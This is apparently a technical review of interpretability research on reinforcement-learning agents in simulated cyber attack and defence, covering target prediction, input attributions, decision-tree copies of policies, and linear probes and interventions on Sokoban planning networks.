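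An ineffective action can still be a sensible decision. A defender often can't tell whether an intruder is on a machine, so it may reasonably respond to alerts by restoring the machine as a precaution. If the machine was clean, the log records an action without effect. The number of ineffective actions also depends on what the simplified state includes. An action that only gathers information may be worth taking even if it changes nothing on any host.

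If attackers usually lose a host to clearing soon after they exploit it, training logs collected from these games will contain many exploits and few examples of the later steps on a host. A classifier trained on these logs could score well overall by learning the common steps, even if it misclassified most of the rare ones.

A competition score shows none of this detail. According to *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures* (2026), CAGE Challenge 4 ranks submissions by mean episode reward, which combines the work that simulated users lose, the services they can't reach and the damage the attacker completes. The reward also includes a one-point penalty for each restored machine, which the published reward tables leave out. Two teams could get the same score even if one restored machines constantly and the other tolerated small intrusions.

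### Predicting where an attacker is going

An observer that has watched an attacker before may be able to predict its next target. *Machine Theory of Mind for Autonomous Cyber-Defence* (Swaby, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) describes a neural network, GIGO-ToM, trained to do this. In psychology, "theory of mind" means the human ability to work out what other people believe and want. GIGO-ToM has no access to the internals of the agent it watches.

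GIGO-ToM has three parts. A character network compresses the attacker's past episodes into a vector describing that attacker. A mental network takes the current episode so far and is meant to capture what the attacker believes and intends at the moment. A prediction network combines their outputs with the current state of the computer network. For each node, it estimates whether the node is the attacker's target and how much of its remaining time the attacker will spend there, with later steps weighted less. The time estimates amount to a predicted attack path. Because GIGO-ToM takes the computer network as a graph and outputs predictions as values on the same graph, it can handle computer networks of different sizes.

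Swaby and colleagues tested it in the YAWNING-TITAN simulator, on tree-shaped networks of 30, 40, 50, 70 and 90 nodes. In each episode, three important users were assigned to new machines, and the attacker tried to reach one of them. The attackers were 1,000 versions of one scripted agent, each with fixed preferences among the three users. At the start of an episode, the attacker chose a target based on its preferences and, to some extent, distance, then took the shortest path there. The observer therefore had to learn which user the attacker preferred and then find that user's machine in a new episode.

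GIGO-ToM identified the targets of 200 attackers it had not seen in training with a weighted F1 score of up to 0.69, after four past episodes per attacker. The F1 score for a node combines precision (how often the node was the target when the model named it) with recall (how often the model named the node when it was the target). The weighted score averages the nodes' F1 scores, weighting each node by how often it was the target. A comparison model with a fixed number of outputs scored less than a tenth as high.

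The score of 0.69 may be less impressive than Swaby and colleagues suggest. They regard it as strong because there were 60 possible targets across the five networks. But any one episode has only three high-value nodes, and in their framework an observer with a full view of the network receives labels that mark them. Such an observer could be right about a third of the time by guessing. A score of 0.69 is still well above that, though by a much smaller margin than it is above one in 60.

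GIGO-ToM was worse at identifying targets in networks with more branches, but the number of nodes had no clear effect. Its results were worse on the networks of 40 and 70 nodes, which have six and eight branches, than on the other three, which have four each. This makes sense, since more branches mean more places where a user might be.

To score the predicted paths, Swaby and colleagues devised the Network Transport Distance. Both the true path and the predicted path are probability distributions over nodes. The distance is the least work needed to turn one into the other, divided by the network's diameter, the longest of the shortest routes between any two nodes:

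NTD(P, Q) = min Σ (probability moved from i to j) × (links between i and j) / diameter.

The result runs from 0 for a perfect prediction to 1 for the worst possible one. For example, five hosts, numbered 1 to 5, are connected in a row, so the network's diameter is 4. The attacker will divide its time equally between hosts 3 and 4. If a prediction gives half the probability to host 3 and half to host 5, the second half must move one link to reach host 4, and the distance is (0.5 × 1)/4 = 0.125. If it gives half to host 3 and half to host 1, the second half must move three links, and the distance is (0.5 × 3)/4 = 0.375. A measure that compared the distributions node by node would treat the two predictions as equally wrong, but a defender who followed the first would be closer to the attack.

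Path errors grew with network size up to 50 nodes and then levelled off. Predictions of the next few steps were more accurate than predictions of the whole route. In the hardest setting, with 90 nodes and the longest horizon, GIGO-ToM predicted a single route in about 80% of cases, with a mean distance of 0.08. In a network with a diameter of ten links, that would be an average error of less than one link. In the other 20% or so, no single route stood out. In the example that Swaby and colleagues examined closely, GIGO-ToM spread its prediction over routes to all three high-value nodes, which would be of little use to a network operator.

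Swaby and colleagues switched off the mental network in these experiments, so GIGO-ToM worked only from the attacker's past episodes and a snapshot taken in the first two steps of the current one. It learned to identify the attacker and predict where it would probably go, but it could not follow the attack as it unfolded, so the character vector would be the same during discovery as during lateral movement.

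The attackers' scripts also contain an explicit target, which a trained policy need not have. Swaby and colleagues used scripts because they are easy to interpret and save time, but they note that the method could also observe trained agents. Accurate predictions of a trained agent's targets would not show that its policy represents a target, because behaviour can be predictable without one. Swaby and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own observer, and suggest testing whether it can attribute false beliefs to an attacker to find out if it reasons about the attacker or has learned a shortcut.

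### Similar scores from different attacks

A trained red agent's score is even weaker evidence of its phases than its choice of actions is. Simon and colleagues wanted agents that could cope with unfamiliar networks, so they modified NASim to generate a new network of five to eight hosts for every episode. Each observation contains only the result of the latest action. If the agent learns a host's operating system at step 5 and scans something else at step 6, the observation at step 6 no longer includes the operating system.

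Their best agent was the one with the running summary, PPO-AO (for "augmented observations"). The summary is a table with one row per host and one column per attribute. After every step, each entry becomes the larger of its old value and the newly observed one:

summary_t = max(summary_{t−1}, observation_t), entry by entry.

Each attribute in the table is 0 until a scan finds it, then 1 for the rest of the episode. The agent also receives the latest observation as a separate input. Without it, many actions would produce an identical input, and the agent would find it harder to learn what each one does.

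The summary omits the flags that record whether an action succeeded or met an error, so an agent can't count its failed exploits from it. It also shows a 0 when a scan finds a service absent, the same as if the agent had never scanned for it. An analyst who wants to label a step as "trying again after a failure" will need the action log.

PPO-AO settled on a good policy after about 1 million training steps. The version with a transformer took about 2 million, and the recurrent version and one that received its last few observations took about 4 million. PPO without memory also completed the task, but needed many more steps per episode. Simon and colleagues plotted the trained agents' action sequences and reported clear differences, not captured by the scores, between the policies.

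The scoring in their simulator may explain how this can happen. The simulator deducts 1 point for a scan and 3 for an exploit, and awards 100 for full control of a sensitive host. Suppose that one of four exploits works on a host. An agent that scans the operating system and the services, then uses the right exploit, loses 5 points. An agent that skips the scans and tries exploits in random order needs 2.5 attempts on average and loses 7.5 points. (Both figures ignore the 10% chance that a correct exploit fails.) The difference is 2.5 points per host, in an episode where the two sensitive hosts are worth 200 in total. The two agents therefore score almost the same, although only the first has a reconnaissance phase on each host.

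### From behaviour to what the network represents

Knowing how an attacker behaves is enough for many practical purposes. A defender who can predict the attacker's next few moves can protect the right machines without knowing how the attacker chooses those moves.

However, an agent's behaviour can't show how its network represents the phase. A network that completes the three-host attack using one bit of memory would produce the same log as a network with a unit for each phase. An observer trained on such logs, like GIGO-ToM, would make the same predictions about both.

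Behaviour can still show that a network distinguishes two situations. If a recurrent agent receives the same message on two occasions, but searches B after one and elevates its rights on C after the other, its hidden state must differ between them, even without a probe to confirm it. It is less clear what the difference represents, since it could be the phase, the step number or the number of connections so far.

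Changing the computer network can rule out some of these. Suppose a researcher inserts another host between B and C, so that the agent reaches C on its third connection instead of its second. An agent that has learned to elevate its rights after two connections will try to do so on the new host, where it should be searching. If the agent searches there and elevates its rights on C, it is following something closer to the phase. To learn where in the hidden state that information is, or whether a linear probe could read it, the researcher still has to record the activations.

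## What has been read from inside trained security policies

Few researchers have looked inside a trained security agent, and most of them studied defenders. Some recorded the network's activations. Others measured how strongly each input affects the choice of action, or trained a simpler model to copy the policy. None of them seems to have recovered the current attack phase from an attacking (red) agent's network.

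### Matching neurons to observations

The most direct attempt comes from Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence (ARCD), a programme led by the UK's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023), a conference poster, describes an ARCD project that applied a method called policy dissection to a reinforcement learning agent in a cyber environment. The poster seems to be the only public account of the project.

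Policy dissection began with agents that control moving bodies, such as robots. Researchers look for neurons whose activity follows an attribute of movement, such as speed or turning. The full method also tests these correlations by intervening. If a neuron becomes more active whenever the robot turns left, researchers can force its activity up and see whether the robot turns left.

According to Revell, the ARCD team extracted activations from the security agent's whole neural network and identified which neurons mattered for which actions. They then showed how to use this information to determine the state of the environment as "seen" by the agent. One plot shows how two neurons correlate with single observations. The team also saw potential in training more neural networks on the final hidden layer to connect the state of the environment with the agent's actions.

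This does not amount to recovering a phase. Revell gives no accuracy figures for the dissection, doesn't mention attack phases, and reports no test in which stimulating a neuron changed what the cyber agent did. A neuron that follows a single observation may only be passing on part of the input. A neuron for credential access in the three-host network would have to combine several findings, so that it is active whenever the agent has an address but no password, whichever host it is on.

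The team also found that later neurons discard "unimportant" information and do not encode every possible observation. This fits the theory that a network can merge situations when the difference between them doesn't affect its return. Revell presents the finding as a challenge, asking whether the agent encodes everything it needs.

This finding affects which layer a researcher should probe for the phase. In a feedforward network where each layer receives only the previous layer's output, information lost at one layer can't reappear at a later one. A probe that finds the phase in the first layer may be reading little more than the input. Finding it in the last hidden layer would be more interesting, although useless information can also reach that layer.

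However, information spread across several neurons can look lost. Suppose one neuron's activity varies widely, and a second neuron's activity is always the same as the first's, plus 1 when the agent holds a password. Neither neuron correlates much with holding a password, but subtracting the first from the second gives 1 when the agent holds one and 0 otherwise. A linear probe could find this difference even though a search through single neurons would miss it.

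Another ARCD project looked inside an observer, apparently an early version of the GIGO-ToM network, which predicts an attacker's target. The team plotted the vectors that describe each attacker in two dimensions, with similar vectors close together. The vectors formed clusters that matched the user each attacker preferred to target. These clusters often matched separate branches of the computer network too, so they may partly reflect where the attacker went. Either way, they describe an attacker's lasting habits, not its current phase.

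### Attention weights in a red agent

Landolt (2025), in *Adaptive Strategy Learning for Offensive Cyber Agents*, a master's thesis at the Eastern Switzerland University of Applied Sciences, is the rare case of someone examining a red agent's network. Landolt trained agents to scan, exploit and escalate privileges, and compared several designs of policy network. One used self-attention, which lets a network draw more heavily on some parts of its input than on others. Each part i has a vector vᵢ and a weight αᵢ, and the layer computes

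output = α₁v₁ + α₂v₂ + …, where the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Landolt presents a heatmap of the self-attention network's weights, captioned "early exploration and later exploitation in training." "In training" suggests that the weights changed as the agent learned, and those changes would not reveal the phases of an attack. Goel and colleagues also mixed the timescale of training with that of an attack. A better test would freeze the trained network and compare its attention weights from step to step within each of many attacks.

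Even those weights would be hard to interpret, because an input with a large weight can still contribute little to the output. Suppose an agent gives a weight of 0.9 to its latest scan, which has a value of 0.1, and a weight of 0.1 to a stored password, which has a value of 5. The password contributes 0.5 to the output and the scan only 0.09, but a heatmap of the weights would make the scan look more important.

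Landolt also found that the self-attention policy had the highest entropy, meaning its actions were the most varied. The other networks relied heavily on specific actions and earned little reward in the test scenario. Varied actions could come from an agent moving through several phases or from one choosing haphazardly.

### What input attributions explain

*Inroads into Autonomous Network Defence using Explained Reinforcement Learning* (Foley, Wang and colleagues, 2022) studies both sides of CAGE Challenge 2. The defender uses a controller to choose between two subagents, each trained against one of the active attackers.

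State diagrams of the attackers, drawn before training, recorded each action, its outcome and the resulting change of state. They used host names instead of network addresses so that episodes could be compared. The diagrams showed that one attacker goes deep into the network while the other searches broadly. A simple rule based on this difference labels an attacker as the broad searcher if it scans two different hosts in the first four steps. The rule identified the attacker correctly in all 1,000 test episodes. The earlier neural controller identified the deep attacker 76.8% of the time and never identified the broad one.

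Such diagrams nearly describe phases, since they show which actions follow which results. But these attackers are hand-written scripts, so the diagrams show the outline of a program, with nothing recovered from a neural network.

In an ablation study, Foley and colleagues tested which inputs the trained defenders relied on by removing one kind of information at a time and measuring the reward. For each host, the standard observation has two bits for activity, such as a scan or an exploit, and two bits for the attacker's level of access (none, user or administrator). The defender trained against the broad searcher normally scored about −18, but it scored about −45 without the scan information and about −781 without the access information.

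That last number shows that the defender depends on the access bits, but it's hard to conclude more from it. If removing the information means setting those bits to zero, the defender's input describes a network that nobody has entered, which calls for little action. A simple rule that restores any host marked as compromised would fail in the same way.

They also computed Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the inputs, and the winnings are one of the network's outputs, such as the score for an action. Imagine revealing the inputs one by one in a random order, with typical values standing in for those still hidden. The Shapley value of input i is

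φᵢ = the average, over all orders, of (output just after revealing i − output just before).

For example, a red agent's score for connecting to B might be 10 if the agent has both an address and a password, and 0 otherwise. If the typical value of each input means the agent doesn't have that item, the input added second raises the score by 10 and the one added first doesn't change it. Each input is added second in half of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 5.

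The attacker's access had the greatest effect on the trained defenders' outputs, followed by scans. The success of the defender's last action had the least effect in the agents that received it as an input. Foley and colleagues take the importance of access to mean that the agents "are aware" that they need to remove attackers. The values support only the weaker claim that the agents' outputs change a lot when the access bits change.

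An input attribution like this does not directly give the attack phase. Shapley values depend only on how a network's outputs vary with its inputs, so two networks that compute the same function have the same Shapley values, even if one has a separate unit for each phase and the other has none. A researcher could train a classifier to predict the phase from the attributions. But once the network is trained and the set of typical values is fixed, the attributions depend only on the current input, so they can't contain information about the phase that the input lacks.

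Attributions can also hide whether a policy distinguishes two phases. User and administrator access mark two steps of the attack on a host, exploitation and privilege escalation. A high attribution value for "attacker's access" doesn't show whether the defender treats the two levels differently. Claypoole and colleagues analysed two defenders, one of them Mindrake, a competition entry from Foley's group, and found that 65–70% of restorations were on hosts where the attacker had only user access. Removing the attacker would have worked as well and avoided the penalty for restoring. The defenders may have treated the two levels alike, or their observations may not have shown which level the attacker had.

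A more recent study, *Amplitude-Belief Reinforcement Learning for Adaptive Cyber Defense in Partially Observable V2X Networks* (2026), applied three explanation methods to a policy that defends communications between vehicles and their surroundings. Across 80 test cases, features of the belief state contributed most to the policy's choices, and their Shapley values rose smoothly as the belief grew stronger. This is reasonable evidence that the policy uses degrees of uncertainty. But the belief is already part of the policy's input, so the study explains how the policy uses it and does not recover an attack phase from the network.

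### Where an attribution can miss a mistake

In *EIReLaND*, Cheung, Claypoole and colleagues compared attribution with three other ways of examining a policy. Their agents protected a server from overload and password-guessing attacks by allowing or blocking connections. Each agent's main input was the four numbers in the sender's IP address, though it could also receive the server's processor and memory use. The agents judged one connection at a time, so there was no attack phase to recover. But the small input makes it possible to check the explanations against the policy's mistakes.

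Two of the methods used the outputs directly. In one experiment, a map of right and wrong decisions showed mistakes where the second number of an attacker's address was small, and where the third was large and the fourth small. The other method used the probability that the network gave to "malicious." When the second number was above about 160, the policy was confident and classified every attacker correctly. Below that, its confidence fell, even in many cases where its decision was still correct.

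Cheung and colleagues did the attribution with integrated gradients, which add up an input's effect on the output as the input moves from a reference value to its actual value. For attackers' addresses, the second number had by far the largest effect, while processor and memory use had almost none. The third and fourth numbers had small effects even in the regions where the mistakes were concentrated, which Cheung and colleagues call a puzzle.

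One possible explanation is that a small effect can decide a close case. The policy blocks a connection if the probability of "malicious" is at least 0.5. Suppose the second number brings that probability to 0.52 and the fourth lowers it by 0.04, to 0.48. The policy then lets the attacker in because of the fourth number, even though its effect is 13 times smaller than the second's. Similarly, the input that makes a red agent switch from searching to connecting might look unimportant in an attribution.

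### Copying a policy into a decision tree

The fourth method was to copy the policy into a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. Cheung and colleagues froze the policy, recorded its decisions and trained a tree to predict them. In the easiest setting, the tree needed only one question, whether the address's first number was 55 or lower. If it was, the policy allowed the address. Legitimate addresses began with 10 and attackers' addresses with at least 100, so the policy had made no mistakes. With this rule, though, an attacker whose address began with 40 would presumably have got through. In the hardest setting, a tree with many more questions showed that the policy also allowed addresses just outside the legitimate ranges.

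A tree can also hide mistakes, because each of its final branches gives only the policy's most common decision in that region and can omit a less common but consistent one. This could be a serious problem for rare attack phases. If an agent spends 5% of its steps in lateral movement and the tree groups those steps with others, the tree may describe the other 95% well and leave lateral movement out.

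A policy that works on any computer network is even harder to copy. In *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents*, Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues (2026) trained defenders in a simulator and tested them on 37 virtual machines under automated attack. The policy was a graph neural network, which passes information along the links between hosts, users and services. Its input includes each item's type and connections but not its name, so the same policy can defend a network with added or removed hosts without retraining.

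Nyberg and colleagues trained a decision tree to mimic one of these agents, but the tree didn't fully represent the policy. They explain that the tree's input was "fully grounded," meaning that it consisted of facts about particular machines. For example, a policy might learn to isolate any host that shows an alert if a neighbouring host shows one too. The tree would need a separate rule for each ordered pair of neighbours, and 37 machines can form up to 37 × 36 = 1,332 such pairs. It would also have no rule for a machine added later, although the policy would.

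Such a tree could still match the policy's actions most of the time. The two trained defenders waited at 85% and 94% of steps, so a tree that always outputs "wait" would match them at those rates. The match rate on the remaining steps would be a much better test.

Nyberg and colleagues suggest that inductive logic programming, which learns general rules with variables in place of names, might extract a readable policy. They did not try it, and write that they can't directly interpret what behaviours their policies have encoded. Their agents have no memory of their own and instead receive as input a database of past alerts, sorted by the attack step they suggest. This input already contains the attacker's visible progress, so a good probe score would reveal little about what the policy has learned.

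### Defenders that receive a stage estimate

Some recent defenders do contain an attack stage, because their designers put it there. Phan, Nguyen and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepStage*, used a recurrent network to estimate the attacker's stage from host and network records, and gave the estimate to the policy. Phan and Bauschert (2026), in *DeepXplain*, added explanations to this defender. For each feature i of the policy's belief b, they calculated how sensitive the chosen action's probability π(a | b) is to that feature:

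Aᵢ = |∂π(a | b) / ∂bᵢ|.

If raising a feature by 0.01 raises the probability of isolating a host from 0.60 to 0.63, the sensitivity is about 3. The method can therefore suggest whether, for example, a high probability of lateral movement led the defender to act.

Phan and Bauschert also used the explanations in training, rewarding the policy when its sensitivities matched the evidence the explanation method had picked out. The average F1 score across stages rose from 0.887 to 0.915, and the share of attacks stopped before critical stages rose from 84.7% to 89.6%.

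The quality of the explanations is harder to judge. Their "explanation confidence" rose from 0.71 to 0.86, but some increase was expected because training directly rewarded this score. A test that removed the parts an explanation had marked as important, then measured how much the model's confidence fell, gives better evidence. The score was 0.79, compared with 0.62 when explanations were added only after training. This supports the claim that the explanations identify evidence the model uses, but it doesn't show that a policy trained only for reward would form a stage estimate by itself.

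In *Learning the APT Kill Chain*, Phan and Bauschert (2026) also estimated the stage without a policy network, by training a classifier on labelled attack records. They report a macro F1 of 0.96, an average that counts rare stages as much as common ones. A score this high shows that the stage leaves traces in the records, but an agent that attacks or defends the same computer network may or may not represent the stage.

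### Has anyone decoded a phase directly?

Apparently no study has decoded the attack phase from the activations of a trained red agent. Four searches of the preprint server arXiv found no such study for any trained cyber policy. The searches covered linear probes, sparse autoencoders (networks that rewrite activations as combinations of a few recurring patterns), mechanistic interpretability, and attempts to read the phase from a hidden state. They did not cover the wider web, or search by name for concept methods, which look for a human idea such as "has a password" in a network's activations. They could therefore have missed a thesis, a company report or a paper that uses different terms.

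The most likely exception is a defending agent. *FOE-Dreamer* (2026) describes a defender with a recurrent belief about the computer network and a separate "opponent embedding," a vector that summarises the attacker's recent behaviour. A recurrent encoder computes this vector from the defender's latest observations and actions. The defender never directly sees the true state, which includes the attacker's progress along the kill chain, so the embedding could well contain an estimate of that progress. The paper's experiments examine the split between belief and embedding, and may help show whether the embedding contains such an estimate. Even successful decoding would recover only the defender's estimate of the phase.

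## Controlled experiments: plans and subgoals decoded with linear probes

Outside security, researchers have used linear probes to decode what an agent will do many steps ahead. Most of this work uses small games, where the researcher sees the full state of the game and can label every step exactly. These experiments come closer to decoding a phase than any work in security does, and they also show that a probe can score well on information the agent hardly uses.

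### How to fit and score a linear probe

With the policy frozen, the researcher records one layer's activations at each step as a list of numbers, h, labels the step with its class, such as an attack phase, and fits

p = softmax(Wh + b).

W has one row of weights per class and b has one number per class, so Wh + b gives each class a score. The softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by raising e to the power of each score and dividing each result by the sum of the results. In the three-host network, scores of 2 for credential access, 1 for discovery, 0 for lateral movement and −1 for privilege escalation would become 64%, 24%, 9% and 3%. Fitting adjusts W and b so that the correct class gets a high probability at as many steps as possible.

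The probe is deliberately limited to a weighted sum of the activations. A large classifier could compute the phase from traces of the input that remain in the activations, even if the agent's network had not computed it. If a linear probe predicts the phase accurately, the network probably already represents it in a simple form.

The researcher scores the probe on episodes she didn't use to fit it. She also fits the same kind of probe to the raw observation, the agent's input before the network processes it. If the probes score 90% on the activations and 88% on the observation, the phase was already almost as easy to decode from the input, and the network has added almost nothing. If the observation score is 40%, the network has made the phase easier to decode.

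If a recurrent red agent sees only its latest result, a probe on its activations could beat the observation baseline simply because the network stores earlier results. A fairer baseline would also include the earlier observations, for example as a running summary. If the probe on the activations still does better, the network has probably combined those results into something closer to a phase.

### Decoding a plan in Sokoban

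Sokoban is a puzzle game in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The player can't pull a box, so one push into a corner can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that learned the game from reward alone, without a built-in model of how the game works.

The agent's network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC). It has three recurrent layers and runs through all of them three times before each move. Each pass is called a tick. Each layer's memory is an 8 × 8 grid, like the board, with 32 numbers for every square. The network can therefore store information about a square at that square's position in the memory, which makes the information much easier to find.

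Bush and colleagues guessed that a planning agent would need, for each square, the direction from which it will next step onto the square and the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Each has five possible values: up, down, left, right and never. The labels come from the record of the finished episode. If the agent pushes a box to the right off a square at move 20, that square's push label is "right" until move 20, and then changes to the direction of the next push there, or to "never" if there isn't one.

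The smallest probes used only the 32 numbers at one square, so with five classes they had 160 weights. Bush and colleagues fitted the probes on 3,000 episodes and tested them on 1,000 episodes from a separate set of levels. They measured performance by macro F1 because most squares have the label "never". Probes at all three layers scored similarly, and far higher than probes on the raw board.

The board shows the complete puzzle, so the advantage of the probes on the agent's activations over the baseline can't come from hidden facts about the level. A good enough solver could work out a route from the board alone, but a linear probe can't, so the network must have computed much of the answer. Letting the probes read a 3 × 3 patch of squares helped the baseline a lot and the probes on the activations very little, so the network seems to store the plan for each square in the activations at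 that square.

The decoded directions, drawn as arrows on the board, usually form connected paths from boxes to targets, with some mistakes. While the network computes, paths grow forward from boxes and backward from targets, often several at once, and the plan can change. In one level, the first decoded plan pushed a box down a short corridor, where it would have blocked the agent's way to another box. Within a few ticks, the plan changed to a longer route that left the corridor open.

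Bush and colleagues also made the agent stand still for five steps at the start of each episode, which gave it 15 extra ticks. The probes' macro F1 rose over those ticks, so the decoded plan came closer to what the agent later did. Among versions of the agent saved during training, those with higher probe scores also benefited more from extra time, measured by how many more levels they solved. This correlation fits the idea that the agent uses the decoded plan, but probe scores and the benefit from extra time could both simply improve with training.

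### Why an intervention is stronger evidence than accuracy

A probe can accurately decode the attack phase from a unit that has no effect on the agent's actions. Suppose a network has two units that are both 1 during credential access and 0 otherwise, but the output layer uses only the first. A probe on the second unit would be right every time, even though changing that unit would never change an action. Because probes on both units are equally accurate, a researcher has to change the units to find out which one the agent uses.

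Bush and colleagues made such changes with the probes' own weights. If w is the row of weights for a class, they added it to the memory at one square:

new g = g + w.

This raises the probe's score for that class. If the network uses the same pattern as the probe, the agent should act as if the class were true.

They built levels with a short route and a long route, where the agent normally takes the short one. To steer it onto the long one, they added the "never" pattern to squares on the short route and a direction pattern at the start of the long route. In half of the levels the route was the agent's own, and in the other half it was a box's. An intervention succeeded only if the agent then solved the level by the long route. For comparison, they repeated the test with random patterns of similar size. There were 200 levels of each kind, and the success rates are averages over five sets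 of probes:

| Layer | Agent's route: probe / random | Box's route: probe / random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% / 33.7% | 56.2% / 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% / 29.8% | 72.7% / 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% / 27.8% | 80.6% / 4.1% |

The random patterns worked surprisingly often, and their success varied widely between sets. Apparently, disturbing the short route is sometimes enough to send the agent the other way, so the 56.2% for boxes in the first layer is fairly modest evidence. Disturbance can't easily explain the result in the third layer, where the probe's patterns redirected the box 80.6% of the time, compared with 4.1% for random patterns.

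These tests also show that the intervention controlled more than the next move, because the agent had to follow a different route to the end of the level. However, Bush and colleagues repeated the "never" part of the intervention at every step, so the agent didn't have to keep the new plan in memory by itself.

### Accurate probes with little effect on behaviour

Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, trained a network of the same design and tested it on difficult levels from a standard collection, not on levels made for the purpose. They also used a more precise intervention. Adding a fixed pattern can change the activations too much in one situation and too little in another. They instead made the smallest change that raised the probe's score to a chosen value α:

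new h = h + (p / ‖p‖²) · max(0, α − h · p),

where p is the probe's list of weights and ‖p‖² is the sum of their squares. For example, if p = (3, 4) and h = (1, 0.5), the score h · p is 5. To reach α = 30, the formula adds (3, 4) and gives (4, 4.5), whose score is 3 × 4 + 4 × 4.5 = 30. If the score is already 30 or more, nothing changes.

Besides the two direction probes, they trained one to predict which box the agent would move next and another to predict which target it would fill next. They then measured how often an intervention changed the agent's behaviour in the intended way:

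| What the probe predicts | F1 | Average effect | Best-case effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of box pushes | 86.4% | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of agent's moves | 72.3% | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2% | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3% | 4.6% | 13.2% |

For box pushes, the probe was accurate and effective. It predicted over 90% of pushes even 50 steps ahead. The best-case figure counts a success if any of the three other directions works, because some pushes would ruin the level and the agent tends to avoid them. This is sensible, but allowing three attempts would raise the success rate anyway. If each attempt succeeded independently 49.3% of the time, at least one of three would succeed 87% of the time.

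The result for the next box matters most for attack phases, because moving a particular box is a subgoal that the agent works towards over several steps, which makes it more like a phase than the direction of one push is. The probe decoded the next box with an F1 of 74.2%, but changing the network's representation of it altered the agent's behaviour only 5.5% of the time. The F1 score therefore doesn't show that the agent chooses a box and then acts on that choice. The network may instead plan the pushes square by square, with the next box readable as a by-product.

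An intervention can fail even if the agent uses the information. Taufeeque and colleagues changed the memory only at the square of the current box, target or agent, and they suspect that contradictory information at other squares caused some of the failures. When they stopped forcing a poor plan, the network usually formed a better one and followed it.

They also trained a smaller network, with one recurrent layer that runs once per move. The probe for box pushes had an F1 of 84% on the larger network and 60% on the smaller one, where its predictions were worst for distant moves. Elsewhere the paper gives 72.3% for the smaller network, so the gap may be narrower. The smaller network also solved fewer levels, as expected if worse plans lead to worse play.

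### Thinking time and pacing

The larger network solved 4.7% more levels when Taufeeque and colleagues gave it six extra steps to compute before its first move. During those steps, the decoded plan became longer and more accurate. In levels that the agent solved only with the extra time, it put the first box on a target about four steps too early when it didn't have that time.

The agent also found a way to give itself extra time to plan. Early in a level, it sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though each step lowers its score by 0.1 points. The decoded plan was worse than usual when a circle began (an F1 of 51%, compared with 68% at similar moments without one), and it improved faster during the circle. Forcing the agent to wait six steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles.

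The network doesn't seem to represent this pacing as a phase, though someone watching the agent would probably call it one. A probe for whether the agent was pacing reached an F1 of only 31.0%, compared with 12.8% for always answering "yes". The agent may pace whenever its plan is unfinished, without any separate signal for pacing. Similarly, a red agent could behave in a way that analysts recognise as reconnaissance without anything in its network corresponding to that label.

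Pacing also suggests that a red agent that stays in one phase for a long time may not be stuck. A recurrent agent that repeats a harmless scan might be using the extra steps to compute. To test this, one could let the agent wait without penalty and see whether it stops scanning.

### From probes to individual channels

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by much of the same group, explains how the Sokoban network builds its plan. It examines all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, where a channel is one of the numbers stored at every square. It finds that many channels directly represent a direction. If a "box right" channel is high at a square, a box on that square will go right. A researcher can read much of the plan from these channels without fitting a probe.

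They counted 59 such path channels and 37 others. Erasing what the path channels had carried over from the previous step reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%. Doing the same to the other 37 channels reduced it by 10.5%, while doing it to 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced it by 41.3%. The larger effect of the path channels is therefore not due only to their greater number.

Some path channels represent moves in the near future and others represent later moves. This lets the network store two plans for the same square, such as when one box will cross it going right and another will later cross it going down. The long-term channel for the second move is active long before the first move happens, and the short-term channel for the second move becomes active only after the first move. A security agent might need something similar for a host that it will search now and return to later.

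The network's weights show how the plan grows. Some weights start short paths next to boxes and targets, and others extend a path by one square, either straight ahead or around a corner. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a path and erase it. Where two directions compete at a square, each suppresses the other until the stronger one wins. This helps explain whether the network evaluates its plans, which the probes left open. Bush and colleagues saw signs that it does, whereas the 2024 study found no value attached to each plan and suggested, with low confidence, that the network does not compare complete plans. The later account describes competition between pieces of a route. A shorter route tends to win because its pieces join up sooner, even though no number represents its length.

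Taufeeque and colleagues also compared interventions on the channels with the earlier interventions through probes. Changing the box channels redirected the agent in 86.3% of cases, compared with 82.5% for the probe. Changing the channels for the agent's own movements succeeded in 53.2% of cases, compared with 20.7% for the probe. They conclude that the earlier probes had found "a predictive, not causal representation," because the probes gave weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan.

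In the two-unit example, both units always match the phase, so a probe may well weight them equally. An intervention along the probe's weights then changes both units equally, and half of the change goes into the unit that doesn't affect the output. To change the other unit by the full amount, the researcher must make a larger change overall, which may put the network into a state it never reaches in normal play. So even if the agent does use the phase, the intervention can have a weak effect because the probe's direction is slightly wrong.

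The highest success rates, 98.9% and 99.7%, came from channels that represent only the agent's next action rather than a longer plan. An intervention that changes the next action therefore shows that the agent uses the pattern, but the pattern may represent only that action. To show that it represents a plan or phase, the intervention must also change later behaviour to match that plan or phase.

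### Subgoals in models that predict actions

In *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning*, Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues (2025) looked for subgoals directly. They trained transformers to predict what expert agents would do next in a small grid world. Each expert had to visit coloured squares in a certain order, and a subgoal was a pair of colours to visit one after the other. The training data included the experts' observations and actions but not their subgoals, so the transformers had to infer each expert's current subgoal from its movements.

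The researchers froze a six-layer transformer and fitted a softmax probe to each layer to distinguish four subgoals. Accuracy rose from about 30% in the early layers to about 50% from roughly the middle of the network onward. The subgoals occur equally often across the training tasks, so guessing would be right about 25% of the time, only slightly less often than the early-layer probes.

The information needed to identify the subgoal isn't always available, which may partly explain the probe's 50% accuracy. When an expert has just started towards a new subgoal, its first steps may fit several colours. The probe gave more probability to the correct subgoal as the expert made more moves, which is consistent with the network gradually updating a belief. It would be more useful to compare the probe's accuracy with that of an ideal observer given the same history. If the observer's accuracy were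 55%, the probe would be close to the limit.

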